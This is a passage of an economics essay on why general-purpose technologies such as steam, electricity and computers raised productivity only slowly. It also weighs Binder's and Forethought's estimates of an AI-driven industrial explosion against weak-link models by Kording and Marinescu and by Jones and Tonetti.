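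Electricity was also expensive or unavailable for many firms. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, and small firms often couldn't afford a generator. Steam turbines then allowed utilities to build larger and cheaper power stations, and a shift from town to state regulation helped them connect local networks. Prices fell substantially after about 1914, and by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 per cent of that capacity. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before.

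Few engineers understood the new factories. David argues that architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details separately for many kinds of plant before enough people had experience. In 1905 Detroit's electricity company began to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering for free, because customers did not automatically gain from unit drive and needed help to apply it.

Managers also had to learn what electricity was useful for. Until the 1890s, most factory owners saw it simply as a way to bring power to the factory gate. Salesmen first promised lower coal bills, and owners noticed only later that output had risen. But ignorance cannot explain the whole delay, because engineers had described nearly all the advantages of unit drive by 1901, about twenty years before productivity surged. Old mills, belt-driven machines and costly power probably explain more of those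 last two decades, although David would add that knowing the principle was not the same as knowing how to lay out a particular cannery or foundry.

### Why steam took even longer

Steam took about 80 years to raise productivity, compared with about 40 for electricity in the United States, according to Crafts (2004) in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that stationary engines, railways and steamships together added only 0.01 percentage points to the annual growth of British output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. They added 0.20 in 1830–50, 0.41 in 1850–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites an estimate that British income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine.

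Allen's account suggests that steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines used so much fuel. Watt's design burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth. In a Lancashire cotton mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water power remained cheaper for many users for decades, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830.

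Mill owners did not have to redesign their buildings for steam, because the engine turned the same kind of shafts as the water wheel. Steam's 80-year lag is therefore evidence of how long engineers took to improve a machine, but little evidence of how long firms take to reorganise around one that already works well.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

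One reason for the delay was that there were still few computers. In 1979 they provided less than 2 per cent of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment, and by 1990 about 14 per cent. David and Wright compare the late 1980s with the beginning of the twentieth century, when few factories had electrified.

They also blame the way firms used personal computers. In the mid-1980s, personal computers replaced the dedicated word processors that offices had bought in the 1970s, because one machine could do many jobs and take new software. Staff produced more reports, and better-looking ones, but the division of work in the office hardly changed. Many firms used the new machines as terminals for the old central computer, much as mill owners had attached motors to existing shafts. Official output figures also left out some of the benefits, such as the better service an airline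 gave its customers by taking bookings at any hour.

Growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. Crafts gives these estimates for American businesses outside farming, based on work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The figures are in per cent or percentage points a year.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From using computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
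| From making them more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Computers and related equipment can account for the entire acceleration after 1995. But about two fifths of their added contribution came from improvements in producing the equipment. That part was a gain for chip and computer makers, so it doesn't show that offices had finally learned to use the equipment.

The faster growth lasted about nine years. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated that output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 per cent from 2005 to 2015. By 2015, output per hour was about 15 per cent below the level the faster rate would have produced. John Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was greatest in industries that made computers or used them heavily. This suggests that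 firms had already made the largest improvements that computers allowed.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson offered another explanation for the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts record little of this as investment, because firms produce it themselves instead of buying it. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms are building up this know-how and rises unusually fast when they start to use it, forming a rough J shape on a graph.

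Suppose the biscuit factory with the new robot arm has 100 workers and produces $10 million of output a year. For three years, ten of the workers rearrange the packing line, write new schedules and train their colleagues instead of making biscuits. Their work is worth $1 million a year, but the statistics don't include it. When they return to making biscuits, the better methods raise output to $10.6 million a year.

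| | Biscuits | Unrecorded know-how | Recorded output per worker | Full output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1–3 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 4 onwards | $10.6m | – | $106,000 | $106,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent and then jumps by almost 18 per cent, though full output per worker never falls and rises by only 6 per cent. To get that 6 per cent, the factory spent $3 million on know-how, which earns it an extra $600,000 a year, an ordinary-looking return of 20 per cent.

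Economy-wide statistics omit both the know-how that firms are producing and the know-how they already use. Early on, investment in know-how grows quickly relative to the existing stock, so the statistics understate growth in total factor productivity. Later, when firms invest less in know-how and use more of it, the statistics overstate that growth.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent higher if the accounts had included the know-how connected with computers and software. They could not observe this know-how directly, so they inferred it from share prices. Investors valued firms that owned computers at far more than the machines had cost. The difference may reflect useful know-how, but it could also reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism.

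Evidence from individual firms avoids that problem. Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, especially older firms. This supports the theory of an initial dip, but productivity can also fall for other reasons, such as a firm choosing a bad system.

### Objections to David's comparison

Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates for steam appear above, thinks there was never much of a paradox, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. Between 1974 and 1990, the period in which Solow made his remark, computers and related equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth. Steam never added as much to British growth. The comparison favours computers a little, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and cannot do the same for steam engines. Without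 that adjustment the computer figure might be about 0.5, which is still more than steam's highest contribution. Before 1919 electricity contributed only about half as much as computers did in their early decades.

However, his method partly assumes that investment in equipment pays off. He calculates how much each type of equipment contributed to growth from the income its owners should earn in a competitive market. If firms had wasted half their computers, the calculated contribution of computers would have been the same, and the waste would have lowered a different line of the accounts. His figures therefore show that firms had invested heavily in computers by 1990, but not that the investment had paid off.

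Other critics have argued that computers improved too quickly for electricity to be a useful guide. David and Wright reply that the use of computers relative to other equipment still grew at almost the same rate as the use of individual motors had between 1899 and 1914. But old equipment can't have delayed computers the way it delayed electricity. Whelan points out in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that firms retire computers that still work because newer ones are so much better. Firms kept their old software, office routines and job descriptions for longer.

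Recent research also casts doubt on the electrical half of the comparison. In 2019 Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Pieter Woltjer published revised productivity estimates for the United States from 1899 to 1941 that covered more industries and took better account of workers' education. They found that productivity had grown more slowly than earlier researchers thought, and that the growth had many separate sources. They rejected the idea that one dominant technology, such as electricity, had lifted all industries together. If they are right, unit drive still helped the factories that installed it, but it explains less of the national surge.

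David and Wright warned against using this history to make forecasts. Two curves can look alike by coincidence, and the path of computers depended on decisions that nobody had yet made. In 2003 they suggested that hand-held devices and networks might bring a new phase of faster growth, as unit drive (giving each machine its own motor) had. The devices and networks spread to almost every workplace, but productivity growth slowed in 2005. The comparison is more useful for identifying what can delay productivity gains than for predicting when they will come.

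### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could help most with the shortage of expertise. A factory owner in 1905 needed one of the few engineers who understood unit drive. An AI system that could design a layout, choose the motors and write the training manual would make that expertise available to every owner at once. It could also test thousands of layouts in simulation and find improvements that managers once discovered by accident, provided somebody had measured how the factory actually worked.

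If AI did most of the planning, the dip of the J-curve would be smaller. The biscuit factory might need its ten workers for three months instead of three years, which would cut the cost of lost biscuits from $3 million to $250,000. The change would still take some time, because staff have to practise a new routine and fix the faults that appear only when the line is running.

Cheap planning would do little to speed up the replacement of old equipment that is still worth using. In the steam mill example, suppose design was a tenth of the new building's cost. If AI made the design free, the owner's yearly cost for an electric mill would fall from $110,000 to $107,000, still more than the $100,000 it costs to run the steam mill.

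If AI found a layout that produced 25 per cent more cloth at the same yearly cost, $110,000 would buy as much output as $125,000 spent on the old mill, and an owner who could sell the extra cloth should build at once instead of waiting. Much of the waiting before 1920 may have been sensible only because owners didn't know how much a redesigned factory could produce. But an owner who knew would still have needed a new building, machines without pulleys and a reliable supply of cheap electricity. In 1900, nobody had yet built the power stations and lines that a small workshop would have needed.

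## The case that AI would bring industry into rapid growth within years

In 1900, workshop owners had to wait for power stations, and the number of available workers limited how fast a country could build them. Some researchers think robots and automated factories would remove this limit by building more of themselves, in what they call an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made this argument in a 2025 note for Forethought. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

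### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought expects industrial growth to start after the intelligence explosion, because office work is easier to automate than physical work. It also expects each round of industrial growth to take longer, because developers can train a new AI system in months, whereas a complex factory takes longer to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how industrial growth could later speed up software progress. Robots would build chip factories, the extra chips would help train better AI, and the AI would design better robots.

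The growth would come in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human labourers, which could begin early because it needs no new robots. Forethought estimates a tenfold gain at this stage, but the evidence is thin. The estimate includes a twofold gain from better individual work, based on studies within single firms, which suggest that the very best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. It also includes a threefold gain from better-run organisations, based on the assumption that AI could bring other firms up to the level of the best.

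A tenfold gain is probably too much to expect from factories. Firms are productive partly because their workers are, so these two gains overlap. Workers also need machines, and Binder's figures, described below, imply that American industry could get only about 40 per cent more output from its existing equipment by running it as hard as it would in a national emergency. Better organisation might add to that, but a tenfold rise would take a great deal of new equipment.

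In the second stage, robots gradually take over manual work. People keep the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, until robots do everything better. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies. Their owners might use them mainly to make more robots, since that would be very profitable.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Forethought expects progress to lead there because small things take less time to make. Some bacteria, for example, can double in number within hours. This stage is much more speculative than the others, and the estimates of early growth do not depend on it.

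### Two estimates of the first doubling time

One of Forethought's two estimates of how fast autonomous robots could double in number compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce goods worth as much as their buildings and equipment. Forethought printed both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because many single companies produce more than $2.6 billion.

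Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots' labour, and that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. After these adjustments, they settle on a doubling time of about a year or less. But manufacturers also need ore, electricity and transport, and a power company needs far more equipment than a manufacturer for each dollar of output. If those industries had to double as well, the whole system would grow more slowly than an estimate based on manufacturing alone.

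The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could do three times as much work, and good direction might double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that this is too optimistic because robot makers would soon need new factories. A company that now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it in one year if robots doubled annually. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling time. These costs suggest a doubling time of one to two years, which cheap AI labour might cut to about one. The method is also weak because a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while robots are scarce. Once millions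 of robots compete for the same jobs, the price of their work will fall and each will take longer to pay for itself.

Forethought gives a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years", partly because production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. The estimates by Forethought and Binder are not independent, because Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, suggested the factory method to Forethought.

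### Experience curves

Robots should become cheaper as companies make more of them. An experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If cost halves after every n doublings, each doubling cuts it by 1 − 2^(−1/n). Forethought collected the first column of figures below from other research, and the second is calculated with that formula.

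| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not provide its data. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy are based on cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

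Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, each doubling would take about 79 per cent as long as the one before. A first doubling of 12 months would be followed by doublings of about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. This pattern must stop at some point, because if it continued forever there would be infinitely many robots in less than five years.

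Davidson and Hadshar use the supply of energy to estimate that point. If 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, the planet could support 10^14 of them. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids that companies had made by 2025. Over that range, the doubling time would fall to a few days on the slowest curve, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest. The last figure is absurd, which shows how unreliable these curves become when extended so far. Fruit flies, which can double in number within days, may be a better guide to what is physically possible.

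A problem also arises much earlier, because growth doubles in speed only if everything the robots need becomes cheaper, including buildings, machine tools and power lines. People have been making these things for more than a century, so doubling their cumulative production takes much longer than doubling that of humanoid robots. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment with a poor experience curve, meaning its cost falls little as cumulative production grows, could hold back the rest.

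### How input-output tables give a maximum growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that began in 2026, Binder leaves out experience curves and counts the needs of every industry. His calculation relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining. The American government surveys businesses every five years to compile its tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Other official figures show what buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

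The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the self-reproduction rate of such an economy, which is the fastest it could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

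A two-industry economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose robots do all the work and count as machines, and nothing wears out. Making $1 of steel a year takes $2 of installed machines. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of installed machines and uses up 50 cents of steel.

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel. The machine shops need $100 of machines and the steel mills need another $100, so the total stock is $200. A year's output therefore adds 50 per cent to the stock, and both industries can grow at that rate. No other mix could sustain faster growth, because steel would pile up if there were more steel mills and the machine shops would run short of it if there were fewer.

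For hundreds of industries, the same condition is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of each industry and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods it uses up, D the equipment it must replace each year, and B the total equipment it needs. The self-reproduction rate is the highest g that any workable mix of outputs can sustain.

### A doubling time of about a year

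Binder applied this to 398 American industries and added two more that supply robots and computing. The table gives his main results, with "emergency use" meaning that plants run as hard as their managers say they could in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Self-reproduction rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use of equipment | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, current use | 0.56 | 15 months |
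| Robots and computing at estimated cost, emergency use | 0.79 | 10.5 months |

These rates are continuously compounded, so the doubling time at rate g is ln 2 ÷ g years, or 0.693 ÷ g. A rate of 0.56 means growth of 75 per cent over a year, and 0.79 means 120 per cent.

Growth today is much slower because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If owners could buy workers along with machines, they would have reason to reinvest much more. The fastest-growing economy would consist mainly of machinery, metals, construction and energy, with few consumer goods.

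The price of robots makes little difference to the result. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four workers, so even free robots would raise the rate only from 0.56 to 0.61. Computing costs are more uncertain. He assumes that a server, including its share of a data centre, costs about $425,000 and can replace about 130 people. The number of people replaced depends on how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

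In Binder's technical results in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at current use from about 15 months to just over two years. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but it suggests a larger effect than Binder describes when he writes that even a tenfold rise would not significantly affect growth.

Doubling the cost of mining and allowing for construction delays reduced Binder's estimate of the growth rate at emergency use to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Data from 18 rich countries gave rates broadly similar to those from the American data, although Binder left Britain and Ireland out of the average because their figures looked distorted. He found no reliable data for China.

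### Why the first doubling takes longer

No country has the mix of industries that grows fastest. Rich countries have too many shops, offices and homes for that, and too few machine-tool makers. The two-industry economy shows why this imbalance causes a delay.

Suppose the same $200 of machines starts in the wrong places, with $180 in steel mills and $20 in machine shops. The economy makes $90 of steel a year. Consumers get $80 of it as cars and tins, and the machine shops use $10 to make $20 of machines. If consumers still get $80 of steel a year, the new machines can raise yearly machine output by only $10 and steel output by only $5.

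| Year | Machines made | Steel made | Steel for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $90 | $80 |
| 2 | $45 | $103 | $80 |
| 4 | $101 | $131 | $80 |
| 6 | $228 | $194 | $80 |
| 8 | $513 | $336 | $80 |

Machine output grows by 50 per cent a year from the start, but steel output grows by less than 6 per cent in the first year. Steel output doubles after 5.7 years and doubles again 2.5 years later.

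Binder uses a similar simplified model for the economy as a whole, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An automated sector starts from nothing. Each year it receives a share s of the old economy's output, and it also reinvests everything it makes. If Y is the old economy's yearly output, the new sector's capital K grows by gK + sY a year. It produces as much as the old economy once K reaches vY, where v is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. The time this takes is:

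T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

With v set at 3 as an illustration, the formula gives these times in years.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

The self-reproduction rate matters much more than the size of the initial investment, because growth soon makes up for a small start. At g = 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by about four years. Binder calculates that the doubling would come after about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of output and after twelve if they put in 0.1 per cent.

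He calls 13 per cent a rough upper limit because Americans now invest that much in buildings and equipment. But most of that money replaces worn-out homes and machines. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would shrink, whereas the formula assumes it stays the same size. Diverting only 3 per cent would raise the result at g = 0.6 from 4.5 years to about 6.9, so the objection does not change the overall conclusion.

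### Energy output and construction delays

In a more detailed version, Binder divides the economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest route from today's mix to the ideal one. The calculation assumes that a planner decides which industries get new equipment, that people keep consuming as much as they do now, and that foreign trade stays fixed.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Binder measures the size of the whole economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. This output grows slowly because it is already large and power stations need so much equipment. At current use of equipment, it doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.7. With emergency use, it reaches these levels after 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years.

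Those figures leave out the time it takes to build new factories and power stations. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to cut the average wait for new equipment and buildings to perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 years. Adding that wait would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four.

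The next table, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, combines construction delays with limits on saving, again assuming emergency use. It shows how many years utility output takes to double and quadruple from its present level.

| Share of output saved | Construction delay | Twice today's output | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
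| 30% | none | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. He describes 30 per cent as roughly today's saving rate, but he also says that people consume about four fifths of output, which would leave only 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the first doubling takes almost six years even without construction delays. His range therefore depends on people saving considerably more than they do now, which they might do if returns were very high.

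A first doubling in four to five years would be fast, but not far beyond what has happened before. China roughly doubled its electricity output between 2002 and 2007 with human workers. Binder expects the second doubling to take about two years in an economy already twice as large, which would be much more unusual.

Binder also found that converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most. Americans own about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but they are using most of them, and houses contain little that a robot factory needs. This weakens one of Forethought's reasons for expecting rapid early growth, that owners would convert existing plant to robot production.

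Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If a simple economy would grow at a rate a without delays, a delay of L years reduces its growth rate to g, where g = a·e^(−gL). The table shows the effect of doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6, for instance by making equipment twice as productive.

| Construction delay | Doubling time at a = 0.8 | Doubling time at a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
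| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Doubling the productivity of equipment halves industry's doubling time when there are no construction delays, but shortens it by only about a third when there is a two-year delay. An AI that designed much better machines would therefore do less for growth if people or robots still took two years to build each factory.

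### Faster methods of production

These results assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods and only replaces its workers. Binder notes that companies chose those methods to suit people who earn human wages. In the third part of his series, he allows the methods to change but still uses only technology that exists or once existed. His central estimate is a self-reproduction rate between 1 and 2, which means a doubling time of four to eight months.

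A mine without human workers needs no canteen, payroll department or driver's cab. Removing such costs and cutting construction delays to the shortest that builders have achieved gives a rate of 0.88, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Binder is more confident in this saving than in the others.

Owners could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. At today's interest rates, a machine that lasts 30 years is often a good investment. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in that time, and almost everything the machine produced would come when the economy was so large that the output hardly mattered. An owner would do better to spend the same money on a larger number of less durable machines.

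Older methods might help for a similar reason. American companies have replaced workers with equipment for decades, which raised output per worker but also the equipment needed per unit of output. Binder calculates that the self-reproduction rate, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with more workers and less machinery could become the better choice. Letting some industries choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, together with the other savings, raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

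This last result is the weakest. Binder could match only 97 of the 398 industries with older equivalents, and for many of these he had to compare inflation-adjusted sales instead of physical quantities. A machine tool from 1987 may cost less to make than a modern one but be unable to make the same parts. His estimate of how far owners would replace machinery with cheap labour has a similar problem, because it relies on studies of small wage changes, whereas he assumes that labour costs fall by more than 90 per cent.

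### From a possible rate to a forecast

All of these figures are for an economy in which machines do every job that production needs. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to this, but argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He thinks that economists who predict slow growth are, in effect, predicting that full automation won't happen. He is right that this is the main disagreement, but his growth rates are therefore not evidence about whether robots will become capable enough.

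The imaginary planner is another generous assumption. In the two-industry example, the planner orders new steel mills before the machine shops need the steel. A private investor who did this might go bankrupt if the machine shops were a year late. Binder expects prices to replace much of the planning, because companies would hurry to supply more machinery and construction as both became expensive. But unlike the planner, investors would also have to believe that the boom would last, and they would need governments to grant permits quickly.

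The assumption of fixed technology makes some of the figures too low. Within a few doublings, the economy would have far more AI researchers than it has human ones today, and they would probably improve its methods. But the assumption also leaves out some costs, because the 2017 methods use cheap oil, which would run out after the economy had grown several times over. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. The tables can also miss shortages within an industry. Binder, posting as djbinder, accepts that he may have missed a shortage of computer chips because chip-making is part of a larger category.

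Countries might also choose to grow more slowly. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that competition would make such restraint unstable. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 but one reinvested only half its output, the other would be producing about twice as much after two years. Rivals would notice such a difference. It is harder to say whether voters would accept years of flat consumption to avoid falling behind, and input-output tables can't answer that question.

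Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and even the claim that it is possible needs some caution, because Binder published the series as blog posts and says he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the technical detail, with heavy help from AI. The basic result is easier to trust because it follows from industry's equipment being worth only a few years of its output.

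Binder's four to five years for energy output to double also start only once robots can do all the work and investors are ready to build. If, to use invented numbers, robots could do all the work five years after AI mastered office work, and investors took two more years to redirect the economy, energy output would double 11 or 12 years after AI mastered office work. Nearly half of that wait would be the capability gap, which Binder's calculation leaves out.

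## The case that the slowest tasks will hold the economy back

People have to do the jobs in production that machines can't yet do, and Charles Jones and his co-authors expect these weak links to hold the economy back. If the biscuit factory's ovens became ten times as fast but its packing line stayed the same, it would sell few extra biscuits.

The argument depends on how well firms can replace a slow input with a fast one. Slow tasks would matter little if firms could easily do without them. A factory that sold its biscuits loose, for example, would need less packing.

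### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily firms can replace one input with another using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity between office work and manual work is one half, and office work becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to manual work, firms raise the ratio of office work to manual work by about 5 per cent. Because the price falls by more than use rises, office work takes a smaller share of their spending. If the elasticity were above one, its share would grow.

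Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this idea to AI. They are a neuroscientist and an economist, and they divide the economy into two sectors. Intelligence production covers everything a person could do remotely. Physical production covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching. Total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

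Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical production, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ does not depend on the amounts of P and I.

With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). If P and I both start at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence to 10 raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With unlimited intelligence, the second term vanishes and output reaches only 2.

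The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, again with equal weights and with physical production fixed at 1.

| Elasticity | Output if intelligence rises tenfold | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

Any elasticity of substitution below one puts a ceiling on output, but if the elasticity is close to one, the ceiling is too high to matter much in practice. Even at an elasticity of one, where there is no ceiling, a tenfold rise in intelligence only triples output.

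The maximum output that unlimited intelligence could achieve also rises with physical production, so if physical production grows by 3 per cent a year, that maximum does too. Over the long run, a weak link therefore limits the economy's growth rate more than its eventual size.

### What happens to wages and output in the two-sector model

Nobody has measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical production. Kording and Marinescu use a baseline of 0.6, taken from research on how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. They raise the share of intelligence tasks that AI does from zero to 100 per cent, keeping the amounts of AI and physical equipment fixed.

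In the model, output rises throughout. Wages rise at first, because plentiful AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then fall as displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs. But this rise and fall in wages is partly built in, because two of the model's weights were chosen to produce it.

Even if the slowest tasks limit output, the limit can be high. Putting the paper's baseline values into its formulas makes output about six times as high when AI does every intelligence task as when it does none, and unlimited AI would raise it to about 18 times the no-AI level. These multiples depend on illustrative weights and an arbitrary starting amount of AI, so they aren't forecasts.

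Wages end up higher than they started if the elasticity is 0.5 and much lower if it is 0.9, although output gains more at 0.9. In another set of runs, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and keeps growing afterwards. If AI doubles every six months and the elasticity is 0.6, wages rise quickly and then level off. If AI doubles every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, wages fall during the takeover but then grow without limit.

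Kording and Marinescu argue that returns to intelligence diminish. They point out that research produces ever less growth per researcher, and that computers added only modestly to growth even at their peak. They also cite surveys from late 2024 which found that chatbots saved American workers 1.4 per cent of their time. The research record seems the most relevant evidence, because it covers decades in which the number of researchers kept rising. The chatbot surveys predate AI systems that can carry out long tasks alone.

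### A model with many tasks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into many tasks instead of two sectors. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when a firm switches it from people to machines. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 in their March 2026 draft.

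In this model, the switch itself brings no gain. Suppose packing biscuits by hand costs $100 a day and the cost of robot packing has been falling for years. The factory switches when the robots' cost reaches $100, so it saves nothing that day. If the robots' cost then falls by 5 per cent a year, the factory saves about $23 a day after five years. The benefit of automation comes from moving a task to machines, which keep improving faster than people do.

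That leads to a simple equation for growth in total factor productivity:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (rate at which machines improve − rate at which people improve)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 per cent a year and a capital share of 35 per cent. They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that 3.6-point gap by the capital share and adding the baseline gives about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches the actual growth rate.

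If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of that growth would not have happened, according to the same draft. Machines would have kept improving, but only at a fixed set of tasks that mattered less and less to total output.

The weakest part of this history is the measure of automation. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. On these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If tasks had moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would explain almost none of the growth.

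The estimate of automation's share of past growth also depends on the version and definition used. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of its February talk, puts the share at around half.

### Computers' share of income and unlimited software

The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers is some independent evidence of weak links. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity were above one, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheaper.

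The rise in the late 1990s doesn't contradict this. In the task model, computers' share grows when firms give them new tasks and shrinks when they get better at tasks they already do. After 2000 the second effect was apparently stronger. This is evidence about how firms used ordinary computers, but weaker evidence about a machine that could take on new tasks much faster.

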